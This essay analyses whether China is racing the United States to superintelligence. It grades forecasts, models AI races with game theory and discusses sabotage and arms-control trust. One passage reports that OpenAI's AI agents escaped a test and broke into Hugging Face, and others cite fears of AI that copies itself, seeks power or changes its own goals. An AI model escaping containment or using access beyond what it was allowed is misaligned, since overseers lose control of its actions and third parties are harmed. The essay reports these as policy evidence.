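*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story. In mid-2026 China's leader, who has long preferred factories to software companies, gives in to the hawks around him and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies begin sharing their methods, and within a year the best researchers are due to join one group led by a fictional company, "DeepCent". China also builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

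The reason is a shortage of computing power. In the story China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. If six companies shared that equally, each would have 2 percent. A single group with half of it would have 6 percent, which is enough to stay in the race but not to lead it. So the leaders also plan to steal the weights of the best American model. They think they can probably do it only once, because the American company will notice and tighten its security. They therefore have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, the same problem Axelrod dealt with in his work on surprise. In the story they wait until February 2027.

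A scenario like this is harder to grade than a list of forecasts. If a scenario contains five events, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has only a 33 percent chance of coming true. One missed event therefore doesn't discredit the rest, so it is fairer to grade each claim separately.

### The score by December 2026

| Claim | Due | What is known by December 2026 | Result |
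|---|---|---|---|
| ***Situational Awareness*** | | | |
| American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | mid-2026 | No public case of a leak on that scale | Unobservable |
| Open models find it much harder to compete | no date | Chinese open models are close behind the American leaders | Wrong so far |
| China can build enough power and chips to compete | this decade | Plenty of power, but too few advanced training chips | Half right so far |
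| Party leaders grasp what AGI means and make extraordinary efforts | no date | Strong state support, but nothing that looks like an emergency | Unresolved |
| ***AI 2027*** | | | |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | mid-2026 | Chinese researchers say they trail by months or more | Roughly right |
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power | mid-2026 | Smuggled and unused chips make this hard to count | Unresolved |
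| China starts to nationalise AI research | mid-2026 | Companies still release competing models | No sign |
| More than 80 percent of new chips go to one site | mid-2026 | No public report of such a site | No sign |
| China steals the weights of the best American model | February 2027 | No well-established public case | Not yet due |
| The best researchers merge into one group | mid-2027 | They still work for rival companies | Not yet due |

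Neither work gave probabilities for most of these claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

The claim about open models, which anyone can download and adapt, is the most clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner expected them to struggle because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. But in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that surprised many in Silicon Valley. Hindustan Times' *China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance* reported that both sides generally considered the American lead small at that time.

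Aschenbrenner could answer that Chinese companies kept up because secrets leaked, as he had predicted. Some copying seems to have happened. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. But this kind of copying only produces an imitation of the model, and it doesn't require spies inside the laboratory. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can tell how much more has leaked.

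In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. This is little direct evidence about China, whose first big decision in the scenario comes in mid-2026. But the scenario's leaders react to AI progress, so slower progress should delay their decisions too. Mid-2026 was about 15 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, China would make that first decision after about 23 months, in about March 2027, and the theft would slip from February 2027 to early 2028.

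The forecast of nationalisation has missed its date, but the idea behind it could still be right. However, anyone can defend a failed forecast by moving the date. If there is still no sign of a national project by the end of 2027, slower AI progress will no longer be much of an excuse.

A persistence baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, would have done better than the scenario. Someone using it in April 2025 would have predicted that China's AI companies would stay separate, that American models would stay some months ahead, and that nobody would catch a government stealing a leading model's weights. All of this was still true in December 2026.

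But the same forecaster would have missed China's refusal of American chips. In early 2025 Chinese companies were buying as many of Nvidia's H20 chips as they could get, so the natural forecast was that they would keep buying. *AI 2027* also missed the refusal. In its story, American export controls keep China short of chips, and China's leaders take every chip they can find.

Forecasting platforms add little evidence, because few of their resolved questions concern Chinese AI. The most relevant is a Metaculus question by Wildeford (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* The crowd of 43 forecasters put the probability at 85 percent, and the question resolved as "yes" on 6 September 2023, for a Brier score of 0.02. On that day a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, so the question may have resolved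 "yes" more because of the Emirates than because of China. The question also asked only whether an autocracy would have a leading laboratory, so its result is not evidence of what a government would do with one.

### What China's plans aim for

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Readers who see a race often start with this plan, but it sets no goal of building superintelligence. It measures success largely by the size of the industry and by the use of AI in factories, hospitals, cities and the armed forces.

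Later policy has put even more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" programme, including more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027. The five-year plan that began in 2026 extends the programme.

Yang (2026) explains the thinking in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), an article in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*. He calls AI a new "production tool" and rejects the idea that it is another kind of mind. He thinks China's advantages are plentiful and stable electricity, millions of manufacturers that can try out AI, large amounts of data, and a state able to concentrate resources. The main weakness he sees is that foreigners control the best training chips. He also worries that China has been better at improving on other people's ideas than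 at coming up with its own, and he hopes that pressure from abroad will force it to find a cheaper route than adding more chips and power.

Yang's article fits the view that China wants AI mainly for growth. But a country that cannot get enough chips has good reason to praise a strategy that needs fewer of them. If chips became plentiful, the same officials might come to favor amassing them.

China's support for open models is similarly ambiguous. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping endorsed them in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai. He presented China as the champion of poorer countries that fear being left behind, and launched a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation that 29 countries had joined. A government that thought the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything would have little reason to let its companies give their best work away. But openness also suits whoever is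 behind, because it wins users and foreign goodwill, and the leader has little to learn from a follower's models. Support for open models would be better evidence of Beijing's views if a Chinese company took the lead, because the government would then be giving away an advantage.

Chinese AI companies do talk about being in a race, at least with each other. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a widely read blog post about how AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He kept working on it anyway because, he explained, other companies would build the same thing if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (ChinaTalk's translation). He also said he didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu was speaking for himself, but his post drew sympathetic coverage in the Chinese media, including in a state-owned outlet.

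### The chips in Hong Kong

Chinese companies have imported very few of Nvidia's H200 chips, and for most of 2026 the main reason was their own government. Washington still allows the sales under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval.

That is nearly 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek said it used to train its breakthrough model. Chinese AI executives have said they worry that American limits on their access to the best chips will make it hard to close the gap, Hindustan Times reported. Leaving so many chips in warehouses would be a very strange decision if the government's first priority were to reach superintelligence as soon as possible.

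China's refusal of Nvidia chips makes more sense if its leaders expect a longer contest, because dependence on Nvidia is a problem that grows over the years. A government that expected one side to win decisively by 2028 would take the chips and worry about its chipmakers afterwards. One that expects to compete into the 2030s may accept slower progress now for a secure supply later. The refusal is therefore good evidence that China's leaders are not racing to win within two years, but it is also what we would expect if they were in a longer race.

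American decisions still matter, since Washington's sudden halt to H20 sales gave Beijing a reason to distrust any later offer. Both governments have kept chips out of China, at different times and for different reasons. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think Washington's willingness to sell H200s suggests that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

Even without a strategy, chips could be stuck in Hong Kong because customs officials, economic planners and industry ministries disagree and nobody will take responsibility for approving them. In that case, the imports are weak evidence of what Xi wants. The July decision to let companies apply for a limited number of chips looks as much like a compromise between agencies as a change of mind.

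### Warnings without a slowdown

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans realise. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework. Its drafters, working under China's internet regulator, wrote that they could not rule out AI that would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so.

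In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In June Premier Li Qiang warned a business conference in Dalian that the risk of losing control of technology was growing, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Primeiro-ministro chinês alerta para risco de humanidade "perder o controle" da IA*. Xi said in his July speech that AI must always stay under human control.

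None of them concluded that China should slow down. That month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong (2026) discussed the break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Zhong took the danger seriously, quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control completely. But Zhong blamed America's market-first approach for the incident and insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

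In a September article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the fullest account of what worries the security services. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six main risks in the article, including a threat to the political regime. Chen was most concerned about what enemies might do with AI. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) lists these threats as false rumours, "cognitive warfare" against Chinese public opinion, espionage, and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in important systems. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of new cyber risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*.

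Chen did not mention the calls from American AI executives to slow down, which had come out the same weekend. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed them as "fearmongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made that response more likely by asking in the same essay for a slower pace and for continued export controls to keep China behind.

The strongest warning came on 16 November, when *Qiushi* published an article saying that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong review of the Chinese debate, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may still reflect only the journal's own view, and it did not call for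 slower development either.

The Party often uses its publications to prepare people for a change of policy, so the *Qiushi* article could be an early sign of one. But an article published ten days later in the Central Party School's newspaper is evidence against that. In it, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, wrote that competition over security was turning from a contest of equipment into one of algorithms. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported that he wanted a national AI system to detect threats, and less dependence on foreign technology.

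In early December two senior Chinese experts rejected a slowdown, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said development was the main thing. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits their designers set. Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

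These statements show that Chinese officials know about the argument that AI could escape human control. So far, officials have written much less about the other belief behind the race forecasts, that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. A government can hold either belief without the other. The first is a reason for safety rules, and the second is a reason to race.

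### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has adopted the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also argues that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities.

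The policy record supports Rendall and colleagues on superintelligence, but their evidence on China is getting old. Most of the works they cite on this date from 2025, before Chinese companies began to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In July 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder of the Beijing company Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on it, in what he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions.

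Rendall and colleagues also warn that their conclusion may not last, because China's leaders could feel forced to race if they come to believe that the Americans already are.

Others see China as racing to catch up, limited mainly by its supply of chips. *Wall Street Journal* reporters, writing in Mint, found that catching up was the main concern in Chinese government offices and laboratories. Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.AI said it had matched Mythos.

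The best single piece of evidence for a race of some kind is that the Chinese government saw a specific American capability that threatened it and demanded an equivalent within months. But matching a cyber tool is an ordinary reaction to a military threat, and one could expect it even from a government with no interest in superintelligence. The catch-up view also has to explain why so many H200s are in Hong Kong if chips are what holds China back. Its defenders have to argue that the government wants to catch up using chips it controls and will accept a delay to do so.

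A different view is that China's leaders have not yet understood what may be coming. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. The LessWrong review similarly gives the impression that Chinese companies are convinced human-level AI is coming but have thought less about what might follow it. If that is right, the government's calm today is weak evidence of how it will act after a shock. In *AI 2027*, too, China's leader holds back until rivals' progress changes his mind.

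The safety frameworks are evidence against this view, because officials wrote in them about a sudden leap in intelligence more than a year before the *Qiushi* warning. The officials may have copied the idea from foreign debates without believing it, as governments often do when they draft long lists of risks, but it is hard to argue that they had never heard of it.

The last possibility is a hidden programme. Public statements cannot rule this out, and China kept its early nuclear weapons work secret. How far the lack of evidence should reassure us depends on the size of the project. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that a project exists:

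- **A national project like the one in *AI 2027*.** It would need a huge data centre and many of the country's best-known researchers. If outsiders would have noticed it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 5 percent.
- **A small team with borrowed chips.** If outsiders would have noticed it only 20 percent of the time, her estimate falls only to about 17 percent.

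A small team would need far more chips to train a leading model, but it could work on algorithms or study a stolen model. It might therefore matter most if the theft in *AI 2027* actually happened.

On present evidence, the most convincing account combines two of these views. China's government wants to match American AI, especially where it affects security, and to spread AI through its economy. It does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, because if it were, it would have let in the chips. But this account covers only its choices up to December 2026. China's leader could change course quickly, and AI models had not yet given the government a reason to do so.

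### What to look for in 2027

The views make different predictions for the coming year:

| If this is right | Expect in 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China is not racing to superintelligence | Public money goes mainly to adoption, and companies keep releasing their best models | The state reserves a large share of its chips for self-improving AI |
| China is in a catch-up race held back by chips | The best Chinese chips go to a few leading companies, and imports rise when shortages hurt | The gap with American models widens, and the government still refuses the chips |
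| China's leaders have not yet understood the stakes | After a shock, policy changes within months | A shock bigger than Mythos brings no change in policy |
| China has a hidden programme | Well-known researchers stop publishing, and large sites use power for no known customer | Another year of satellite images and company releases leaves nothing unexplained |

A shock could push policy in either direction. In November a *New York Times* opinion article predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed the prediction and said that China's progress came from careful policy. But the Party runs the newspaper, which has to defend that policy, and in 2020 few investors expected the crackdown on technology companies. The cycle Angela Huyue Zhang described suggests that Beijing would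 crack down if AI caused a serious problem at home and retreat once growth suffered, but it would be much less useful for predicting when, as with the end of zero-Covid.

The government's response to Z.AI's project on self-improving AI may be the best evidence of which view is right. Giving Z.AI scarce chips for this work would be the first clear sign that the government wants more than widespread use of AI and parity with American models. If regulators adopt Gao's proposal and restrict systems that can change their own goals, they would limit one of the most direct routes to superintelligence. If the government leaves the project alone, forecasters will learn little, because governments ignore most corporate ambitions.

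Chip imports are easier to measure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to no race, 40 percent to a catch-up race, 15 percent to China's leaders understanding the stakes late, and 5 percent to a hidden programme. She thinks China has a 10 percent chance of approving imports of at least 300,000 H200s or better chips in 2027 if there is no race, 40 percent if it is catching up or its leaders have yet to understand the stakes, and 30 percent if there is a hidden programme. Her overall estimate of the chance of approval is then about 28 percent.

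If the approval comes, she should lower her probability that China isn't racing from 40 to about 15 percent and raise her probability of a catch-up race to 58 percent. If it doesn't come, she should raise her probability of no race only to about 50 percent, because she already expected another year of chips piling up in Hong Kong.

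## How do beliefs about a rival change the race itself?

Two governments may race only because each expects the other to. Whether this happens depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. If that gain is modest, a government that is confident its rival will hold back may hold back too. If the gain is large enough, the government will race even when it is sure the rival will not, so a better forecast would not change its decision.

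### When a forecast matters

Suppose a government must choose between racing to build more capable AI and holding back, and its rival faces the same choice. The government values the four outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 7 | 3 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here because a hurried project might go badly wrong. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the government can expect:

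- 10*p* from holding back
- 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p* from racing

Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 3 + 4*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.5. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 9. Racing then yields 3 + 6*p*, and the government should hold back only if *p* is above 0.75. If racing alone is worth 11, racing yields 3 + 8*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from holding back for any *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 10 each they get if both hold back to the 3 each they get if both race.

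The same payoffs show how much intelligence about the rival is worth. At even odds, a government in the first game gets 5 on average whichever option it picks. If it could learn the rival's choice in advance, it would get 10 half the time and 3 the other half. That averages 6.5, a gain of 1.5. When racing alone is worth 9, the gain falls to 0.5. When it is worth 11, the gain is zero, because the government would race whatever the rival did.

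### Which game is it?

People who favour racing usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view, arguing that its supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or speed up by diverting resources from reducing risks. Despite the title, the outcome depends on the payoffs. Countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

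Two of their assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that exactly one country always develops AGI, so the two cannot agree to leave it unbuilt. The second is that both countries see AGI's benefits and risks in the same way, so neither can misjudge the other's beliefs about AGI.

A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, drops the first assumption. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning the race is worth *W* and losing it costs *W*. The winner has a chance *q* of losing control of its AI, which would cost both sides *D*. A government that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If this is below zero, the government would rather hold back as long as its rival does. If *D* is nine times *W*, this happens when *q* is above 10 percent.

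The post concludes that an agreement is possible in principle above that point, and that the hard part is assuring each side that the other will comply. How much assurance a government needs follows from the same payoffs. It should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do so is above (1 − *q*)*W* ÷ *qD*. With *D* nine times *W*, this gives:

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
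|---|---|
| 5% | no forecast is enough |
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

So mutual restraint can be hard to reach even in an assurance game. At 11 percent, a government that was 85 percent sure its rival would hold back should still race.

These figures depend on how leaders weigh victory against disaster. One commenter on the post noted that a leader might hope superintelligence would let him live far longer, and so value winning much more. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of losing control reaches 50 percent.

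The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If American officials put it at 5 percent and Chinese officials put it at 20 percent, the Americans will race. If the Chinese know this, they will race too, even though they would have preferred mutual restraint. A forecaster needs to know what each government believes about the technology as well as what it wants, so the Chinese warnings about losing control of AI are useful evidence, although none called for a slowdown.

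Fear of disaster does little to restrain a government that is sure its rival will go ahead. It faces the same danger from the rival's AI whether or not it builds its own, so *D* drops out of the comparison in the blog post's payoffs, leaving only the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that if the winner gains a big enough advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. By contrast, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

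### Trading safety for speed

In practice a government or company can also race by degrees, for example by skipping some of its safety tests. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice:

1. Each team has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI.
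4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last number, *e*, measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

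When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

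Under that rule, overestimating a rival, as American officials did during the missile gap, can also raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is 1 and a team leads by 0.6 but believes it leads by only 0.1, it will cut its safety level to 0.1 and run a 90 percent risk of disaster. It could have won with a 40 percent risk.

Better information can still make the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

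| Maximum skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. When *µ* is 2, teams that know each other's skill run a higher risk than teams that know only their own, because some discover that a rival is close behind and cut safety to stay ahead. But when *µ* is 1 and enmity is low, knowing the rival's skill makes the race safer, because a modest lead is then enough for the leader to take full precautions.

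More competitors usually increase the danger. With *µ* at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60 percent with five.

### When it helps to know more

In that model the team with the best score always wins. Real research also involves luck, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to the model. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead in score greatly increases the chance of winning. In its formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and 98 percent when it is 20.

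More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety gives a bigger advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether two states are safer knowing each other's strength or only their own. States that learn each other's strength may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut safety sharply. In the main example, the added danger outweighs the added safety only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the states are safer knowing each other's strength.

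A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists knew enough to forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and the United States spent heavily on building one. If AI follows that course, sharing information about progress would reduce the danger early on and might increase it near the end. But nobody can measure how decisive the AI race is, and governments may disagree about it.

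The historical cases are weaker evidence than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Yet by 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Accurate information evidently didn't remove the United States' reasons for building more.

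Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocrats mind a disaster less than democratic leaders do, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The democracy only has to believe the assumption for this result to follow, so American officials who wrongly thought Beijing was careless would have the same reason to cut safety as officials who were right.

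Both models deal with knowledge of a rival's strength but leave out uncertainty about its aims. Forecasters of China often disagree most about those aims.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that expects to lose a race could try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival that was close to dominance. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from seeking dominance through AI.

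Beliefs that justify racing to build superintelligence can also justify attacking the state that is ahead. Supporters of a race commonly assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds superintelligence. An American official who accepts the assumptions could still favour racing, but only by arguing that China doesn't share them or could not act on them.

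Sabotage needs much less certainty than a military strike. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival became dominant, and thinks the chance of this is *b*:

- A strike on the rival's data centres costs 40, including the risk of retaliation, and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival. It is worthwhile if 50*b* is more than 40, so *b* must be above 80 percent.
- A cyberattack costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of stopping the rival. It is worthwhile if 10*b* is more than 2, so *b* must be above 20 percent.

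These numbers are invented, but many others would also produce a large gap between the two thresholds. We should therefore expect cyberattacks well before missiles, and a fairly uncertain forecast could be enough for a government to launch a cyberattack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. On this last point they cite a sceptical RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work".

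History supports some of this doubt. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. Governments have been much more hesitant to attack stronger rivals. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it in 1963. The Johnson administration decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. An attack would have rested partly on American officials' mistaken forecast that a nuclear China would be far more aggressive. China instead kept a small arsenal for decades.

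Even a successful strike can strengthen the rival's determination. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor led Iraq to begin a secret bomb programme. An AI project might recover more easily than a reactor, since engineers can copy a model's weights to another site in advance.

Nuclear programmes may be a poor reference class for an AI race, because one more nuclear-armed country rarely threatens to dominate all the others. Rendall and colleagues note that in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also turn a crisis in Taiwan into a war over the supply of chips.

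*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage against a rival that is close to dominance, so the lack of any public case of sabotage between the superpowers' AI projects is little evidence for or against the prediction.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

With the payoffs at the start of this section, two governments will both hold back if each thinks the other is 55 percent likely to do so. If an alarming report lowers both estimates to 45 percent, both will race. A forecaster who gave a 90 percent chance of a race will then have a Brier score of 0.01 even if her own report caused it, so the score cannot distinguish predicting a race from helping to start one.

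Precautions can have a similar effect. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. For example, if the United States moved its best AI research to secret military sites to prevent theft, Chinese officials might conclude that it was preparing a weapon.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a warning that China will steal a leading model leads an American company to improve its security, the theft may never happen, and the warning will then look wrong even though it was useful.

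American talk of a race does not seem to have produced the Chinese project it describes so far, even though a commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Beijing's push for an equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos suggests that it reacts more to the capabilities of American systems than to American talk of a race. But that is a single case, and years of such talk may have made Chinese officials more inclined to see Mythos as a threat.

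### Who made it a race?

American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

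*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies use the race to argue against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

Many of the people who tell this story profit from it. Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. After warning of a race in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. The fund doesn't show that he was insincere, because people often invest in what they expect to happen.

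Transformer has a stake in this subject because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also backed two research organisations that Transformer says seem to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China.

One objection is that the rivalry predates the lobbying. In 2015 the United States blocked the sale of Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers because it suspected the machines were being used in nuclear weapons research. Even Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 AI plan. The sweeping chip controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT's release, and Nvidia has opposed such controls because they reduce its sales. So the industry has not been united, and Washington had its own reasons to compete.

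Both accounts can be partly true. Rivalry explains why American officials were ready to believe in a race, and lobbying may explain why many came to think AI safety rules would make America lose it. Abiri gives a reason to doubt that the rules would have this effect. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules may not last. If so, racing while the other side holds back is worth less than the companies imply, and the race is more likely to be an assurance game.

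Government records would help separate the two explanations. If officials were privately alarmed before companies began their campaigns, rivalry was probably the main cause. If officials' assessments repeated the companies' figures and phrases afterwards, lobbying mattered more. Researchers could also study countries such as Japan and India, which have tense relations with China but no AI companies on the scale of OpenAI or Google. If officials there also describe superintelligence as a race that someone must win, American companies' lobbying of their own government cannot be the whole explanation, though those officials may have borrowed the idea from Washington.

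In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, which partly tested whether the government's belief in a race depended on those companies. If it did, the belief should have weakened, but Trump insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Other companies were still promoting the race, though. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had called for actions to speed up American innovation and slow down the country's rivals. Officials may also keep believing in a race after some of the people who promoted it have changed their minds.

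## Would an authoritarian government keep an agreement on AI?

An authoritarian government would probably keep an AI agreement if it expected others to catch it cheating and punish it. Past conduct gives little reason to rely on its promise if nobody could check. Some studies find that democracies are more reliable, but democracies also withdraw from agreements, and the United States has left several. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

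### Which governments cooperate

Many political scientists used to think democracies were better at cooperating. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, for example, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff linked trade agreements to the control voters have over leaders. A leader who can lose an election has more to gain than an autocrat from signing a deal that shows voters he isn't raising tariffs to please a favoured industry.

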